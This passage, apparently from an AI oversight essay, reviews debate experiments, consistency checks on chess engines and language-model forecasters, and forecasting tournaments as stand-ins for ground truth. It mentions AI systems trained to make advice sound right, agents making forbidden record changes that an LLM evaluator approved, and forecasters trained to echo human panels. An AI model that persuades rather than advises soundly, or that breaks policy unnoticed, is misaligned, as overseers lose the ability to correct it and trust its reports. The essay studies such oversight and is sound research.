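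The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues offers some evidence from open-ended work. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and told them to get AI reviews of their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Finding the faults seems to have been easier than fixing them. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about the agents' drafts, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research.

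The advantage may shrink as the work gets harder. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* points out that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate, giving the example of a business plan that is persuasive but full of holes. Someone who couldn't design a pension reform could still find an arithmetic error in one or look up a cited statistic, but no such check covers the whole decision.

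### Why they might not

In all five settings, an observer who disagrees with the answer key counts as wrong. That scoring doesn't work when the disagreement is about values. An AI system might predict how a higher pension age will affect employment far better than a builder could, but it has no obvious advantage in deciding how much the builder should mind working until 67. The builder isn't really a lay observer on that question. The earlier results would apply to the builder's beliefs about the effects but not to the builder's priorities, and a single verdict of "reject" doesn't separate the two.

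The lack of feedback also affects how the AI system is trained. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Developers can still reward a system for answers that people like. A system might therefore be no better than a competent official at designing policy but superhuman at making its policy sound right. A chess engine's only advantage is its skill at chess, so a test using chess could underestimate this danger.

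A decision can also help produce the outcome that is later used to judge it. Suppose an AI system advises a government to build up the battery industry in one region. The government invests, companies and engineers follow, and ten years later the region is thriving. An observer who approved the advice appears to have been right, but the other region on the shortlist might have done just as well with the same investment. The physician's typhoid predictions came true for a similar reason. Funding a research programme can also help it succeed, because the money attracts able people, who then produce results. A chess engine's evaluation of a move doesn't affect whether the move is good, and a small investor's trade barely affects the price.

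### How much the task matters in existing experiments

Experiments with debate between AI systems partly test whether results transfer, because researchers have tried debate as an aid to judges on different tasks. In a typical experiment, two models defend different answers over several rounds, and a weaker judge then chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

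In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The accuracy of language models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%.

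Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tried debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using language models weaker than the debaters as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for an answer chosen at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information but less ability.

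A large benefit on one task was therefore a poor predictor of the benefit on the next. This makes sense, because a genuine quotation gives the judge a reliable fact, while a correct step in a difficult argument helps only a judge who can see that it is correct. An adviser on pension policy can quote employment statistics that the observer has never seen, but no quotation can settle whether the policy is wise, so the observer must also judge the adviser's argument.

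*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a more political subject, using judges with different prior beliefs about COVID-19 to assess disputed factual claims about the disease. Debate improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2 points for judges whose beliefs already matched mainstream science and 4.7 points for sceptics, so the benefit of an aid can depend on the observer's beliefs as well as on the task. The claims had answers that experts accept, so the study tested disagreement about facts, not about values.

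*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that the question matters. In the study, AI agents handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers and could change the company's records. Two people independently graded 120 of the conversations on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, had been right to change the records or leave them alone, and had followed the company's written policy.

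The table compares their agreement with the accuracy of automatic evaluators. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is how often an evaluator matched the final human label, weighted so the sample represents all 2,160 conversations in the study.

| Question | Graders agreed | Kappa | Best automatic evaluator | Always answering "yes" |
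|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the task done correctly? | 84% | 0.69 | 82% | 57% |
| Was the decision about the records right? | 75% | 0.48 | 76% | 56% |
| Did the agent follow the policy? | 74% | 0.31 | 67% | 69% |

No automatic evaluator judged policy compliance better than a rule that called every conversation compliant. The two human graders had the policy in front of them, but in the first round they agreed on compliance only 65% of the time. They then met and decided to count a conversation as compliant if it ended in a permitted state, even if the agent had corrected mistakes along the way. The figures in the table come from their second attempt, so part of the ground truth is a convention that the graders had to invent.

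The same people judged the same conversations throughout, so the differences come from the questions, not the material. An evaluator's score on task success would have predicted its score on compliance poorly. But only two people did the grading, one of them Im, and the agents used the fairly old GPT-4.1 models. It is also much easier to say whether an agent followed an airline's cancellation policy than whether the airline should have that policy.

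The study gives a further reason to doubt verdicts based on a smooth conversation. One automatic evaluator, a language model that read the transcript without the policy or the correct answers, accepted on task success about 92% of the conversations that people had marked as failures. In 11 of the 120 graded conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change to the records, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy protected. The language model approved all 11, with or without the policy. A simple program that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred caught every case.

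### Whether AI is falling behind on open-ended work

The capability gap may be smaller on open-ended decisions than in chess or proofs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment they helped run, the one with the two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, and did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

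The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but the faults were not subtle. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings and left more than half of their budget unspent. The agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed. People gave the agents their questions, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI system can choose a good research programme.

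METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those tests with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the best models' evaluation designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

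These results support the claim that a gap exists, but they don't clearly show that it is growing. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. That growth can't be compared with moving from clearly below a standard to just above it, because the two measures have no common unit. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some evidence of a widening gap. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. However, real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides being hard to score.

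If experts are still better than AI at open-ended work, researchers can run sandwiching experiments on it now, using AI-written research plans or policy papers. The authors who rejected the two AI papers were confident in their verdicts, but they had spent months on the same questions. A lay reader given only the papers might have found them respectable.

### Predicting one setting from the other four

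To test transfer directly, researchers could have the same observers judge decisions in four of the five settings, with and without an aid such as a debate. The researchers would use the results to predict how much the aid will help in the fifth setting, and publish that prediction before measuring the effect. Repeating this with each setting left out in turn would give five predictions to score.

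The simplest prediction is that the aid will raise *d'* in the fifth setting by its average gain in the other four. The table shows this prediction for two imaginary aids.

| | Chess | Forecasting | Proofs | Trading | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A, actual gain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Aid A, predicted gain | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Aid B, actual gain | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
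| Aid B, predicted gain | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A prediction is useful only if it beats the assumption that the aid does nothing. If *g* is the actual gain in a setting and *ĝ* the predicted one, a suitable score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum (g-\hat{g})^2}{\sum g^2}$$

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and assuming no effect scores 0. Aid A scores 0.64, so its results carry over fairly well. Aid B scores −0.44, so predicting its effect in one setting from the others is worse than assuming no effect, even though the aid helps slightly on average. An observer who adopted Aid B for pension advice because it worked in chess and proofs could easily judge worse than before.

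The experiment would be large but feasible. At a *d'* of about 1, measuring a gain with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly 690 sound and 690 unsound decisions with the aid and the same number without it, or about 2,800 verdicts in each setting. It takes more if the same observers and decisions appear repeatedly. In forecasting and trading, researchers would have to create the unsound decisions, for example by altering a forecast. Using planted errors in every setting would make the results comparable, but it might make the settings look more alike than they are.

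Existing data suggest the predictions could be poor. When Marcoci and colleagues gave seven problems to untrained online workers, the share of correct choices ranged from 51% to 98%. Predicting each problem's share from the average of the other six gives an error of about 18 percentage points. All seven problems came from one study, with the same kind of people and the same instructions, so differences between chess and medicine could be larger.

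To make better predictions, researchers would have to account for how the settings differ. For instance, they might expect debate to help more when the debaters can quote evidence that the observer can verify. But with only five settings, a statistical model that used all six features in the comparison table could fit the results perfectly and still predict nothing, so the researchers would need to choose one or two features before seeing any data. The most informative prediction would probably be for medical treatment decisions, where patients' priorities matter and the rejected option's outcome is usually unknown. If results from the other four settings can't predict how well people judge those decisions, there is little reason to expect them to predict how well people judge a decision about the pension age.

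## Substitutes for ground truth and how they have been tested

If nobody will ever find out whether an AI system's advice on the pension age was right, an overseer can check other things, such as whether the advice contradicts other advice it has given or whether the system's short-term predictions come true. Researchers have tested several such substitutes on chess positions and on forecasts whose outcomes later became known, so there is some evidence of how well they indicate whether an answer is right.

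### Contradictions that a beginner can find

A *consistency check* tests whether a system's answers to related questions are compatible. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) relies on the fact that the true answers to some questions constrain one another, even when nobody knows those answers. For example, Argentina can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. A forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has therefore made at least one mistake, though the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

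The size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the error. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and gives everyone else combined a 70% chance. The two forecasts add up to 120%, so at least one must be off by 10 percentage points or more. Their expected Brier score, averaged over the two forecasts, is at least 0.01 worse than that of the true probabilities.

This suits lay observers because they only need to understand the rule, not the decision. If the rule is sound, they also can't raise a false alarm.

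Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela for consistency, using rules simple enough for a beginner to understand. Leela's evaluations are estimates, so they can contradict each other. Swapping White's and Black's positions shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. Playing the move Leela recommends should also leave the evaluation almost unchanged.

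The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount, in percentage points of expected score.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 2.5 points | More than 12.5 points | More than 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
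| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A club player who could not judge the position could still see that the two estimates contradict each other.

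Leela searched only 400 positions for each evaluation, which Fluri and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. Searching eight times as many reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The engine Stockfish also gave contradictory evaluations. Random sampling becomes inefficient as failures get rarer, so the researchers also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's evaluations as inconsistent as possible. It found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

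The paper's results for language models are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of GPT-4's forecasts also showed sports records getting worse over time, which is impossible. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question first reduced the 10.9% to 2.9%, but made its answers to reworded versions of the same question slightly less consistent.

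Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether suspects should get bail. People disagree about the right decision, and courts never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved, but a longer criminal record should not help a suspect. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse.

The same approach could work for the pension decision. Suppose an AI system recommends against raising the pension age when it would cost older workers $5 billion, but recommends raising it when the cost is $6 billion and nothing else has changed. People who disagree about how much those losses matter can still see that the answers are inconsistent, because no set of priorities that counts the losses as bad would produce both. An AI system that chooses research proposal A over B, B over C and C over A is also inconsistent,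 because no ranking of the three fits all its choices.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Passing a consistency check doesn't prove that any answer is right. An engine that called every position even would pass all four chess checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question also gives each event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. If a system overestimates how many people can keep working until 67, its forecasts of employment, tax revenue and disability claims may be consistent with one another but all wrong.

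Consistency could still be a useful clue if consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models and ten consistency checks. One of their measures of inconsistency was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the US presidency should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on either party that pays $1 if it wins. A trader who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

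The most informative check involved conditional forecasts. If a party has a 50% chance of winning, and a bill has a 40% chance of passing if that party wins, the chance that both happen must be 20%. Violations of this rule correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The more a forecaster's predictions contradicted each other, the less accurate they tended to be. But the check on events and their opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters were slightly less accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.85.

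The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency), so luck probably inflated it. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Their error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. Consistency seems to predict accuracy better than general ability does, but it is unclear how much better.

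Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The model then did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster correctly gives it 70% but also gives a 50% chance that it won't happen. Lowering both forecasts by 10 points makes them consistent, at 60% and 40%. They are now better on average, but the first, which was correct, is off by 10 points.

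Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a forecasting system built on the newer GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself. They compared several fixes on questions from ForecastBench. The table shows the change in Brier score (lower is better) and in the size of contradictions between forecasts for sets of outcomes where exactly one must occur.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
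|---|---|---|
| A model trained to reconcile the forecasts using the system's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten runs of the same forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained language model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model made them both more consistent and more accurate, but consistency may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because the model's training also rewarded accuracy on questions that had already resolved. Without the system's written reasoning, the gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Nobody could train a model this way on decisions that never resolve, though training on other questions might carry over.

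A longer test is under way. In 2024 Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone who runs the checks before the answers are known can later see whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate over several years.

### Early results and long-run forecasts

A forecaster who makes predictions about 2100 can also make predictions about the next few years, and these can be scored much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics forecast both near-term events and the risk of global catastrophe. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

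The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue.

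Near-term accuracy also didn't indicate which long-run forecasts to believe, since its correlations with participants' estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Forecasting skill could still matter for long-run questions. Only 38 questions had resolved, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, and when two people make the same prediction for 2025, the result can't show which of them is right about 2100.

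In a later project by the institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose both groups agree that a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if such a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance otherwise. If the sign appears, the concerned group should raise its estimate to 33% and the sceptics theirs to 0.24%, which leaves them disagreeing almost as much as before. To find out whose view is better, they would need questions on which their predictions differ.

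The tournament also offered money for persuading others, partly because the institute wanted to test whether persuasive reasons are an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them soon. With so little persuasion, the tournament could hardly test whether the most persuasive participants were the most accurate, and the institute's summary of the resolved questions doesn't compare persuasiveness with accuracy.

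The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and the institute also plans to measure accuracy on questions for 2050. The results would show directly whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight or 28 years.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Forecasters may put in little effort if their forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth, they can best match its median by doing the same.

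The researchers illustrate this with a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie each win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who switches while the other two don't loses the prize, so the prize alone doesn't favour the careful answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same figure, their best option is to do it too.

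Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the third had its prizes awarded by lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, where lower is better and zero is the lottery group's average.

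| Group | Error of the best guess | Error of the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes drawn by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, scoring people against superforecasters worked about as well as scoring them against outcomes, and clearly better than not scoring them. It worked slightly less well when each person's high and low estimates were included. But the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, so the participants were predicting people who had a reason to get the answer right. Neither team has that reason when a question never resolves.

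The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose the true answer is 100, but both teams rely on the same faulty model and say 70. Someone who realises this will lose money by saying 100. Large teams can help when the answer depends on an obscure fact, because somebody on the other team may find it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. But team size doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake.

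A superhuman forecaster would often be in the position of the person who knows that the answer is 100. Rewarding it for matching a human panel would train it to report what people believe, even when its own estimate is more accurate. Using two AI systems as the two teams would avoid this, but systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes and would then score well for agreeing on wrong answers.

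The tournament on existential risk has a similar problem. The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk, but this supports the lower estimates only if the group as a whole was roughly right.

### When panels agree and are wrong

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring with two teams of about a dozen top forecasters. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020.

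This agreement did not reveal that the forecasters expected far too few deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That error alone could be bad luck, since their median forecast included a 5% chance of more than 450,000 deaths. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

The ranking of policies is harder to check, because nobody observed the same country with and without each policy. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had ranked these as the most effective single policy. The forecasters were judging a stricter order than most US states imposed, so this comparison doesn't show that they were wrong.

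Panels can agree on a wrong answer because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between members. Suppose each expert's estimate contains a shared error with a standard deviation of 20 points and an independent personal error with a standard deviation of 30. The average of 12 experts then has an error with a standard deviation of about 22 points, and increasing the panel to 100 experts reduces this only to about 20. The difference between the averages of two 12-expert panels, however, has a standard deviation of only about 12 points, so judging the panels' accuracy by their agreement would overstate it.

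Averaging improved accuracy in the existential risk tournament, but not enough to beat the formula that extended current trends. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Experts and superforecasters also tended to err in the same direction. On four AI benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters only 9.7%. Both groups expected too little progress in AI, and both expected too much in climate technology:

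| 2024 result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. An overseer who had learned from the AI results to trust experts over generalists would have relied on the less accurate forecast for hydrogen.

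An expert panel's record is therefore most useful for questions similar to those it has already answered correctly. For example, surgeons' ratings of gastric bypass videos predicted complications, but similar ratings didn't predict overall complication rates for another obesity operation. Researchers could measure how well a panel's record carries over to new settings by running the hold-one-setting-out test with expert panels instead of lay observers.

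A panel's verdict on the pension age would also depend on its members' values, so different members could reach the opposite verdict from the same forecasts.
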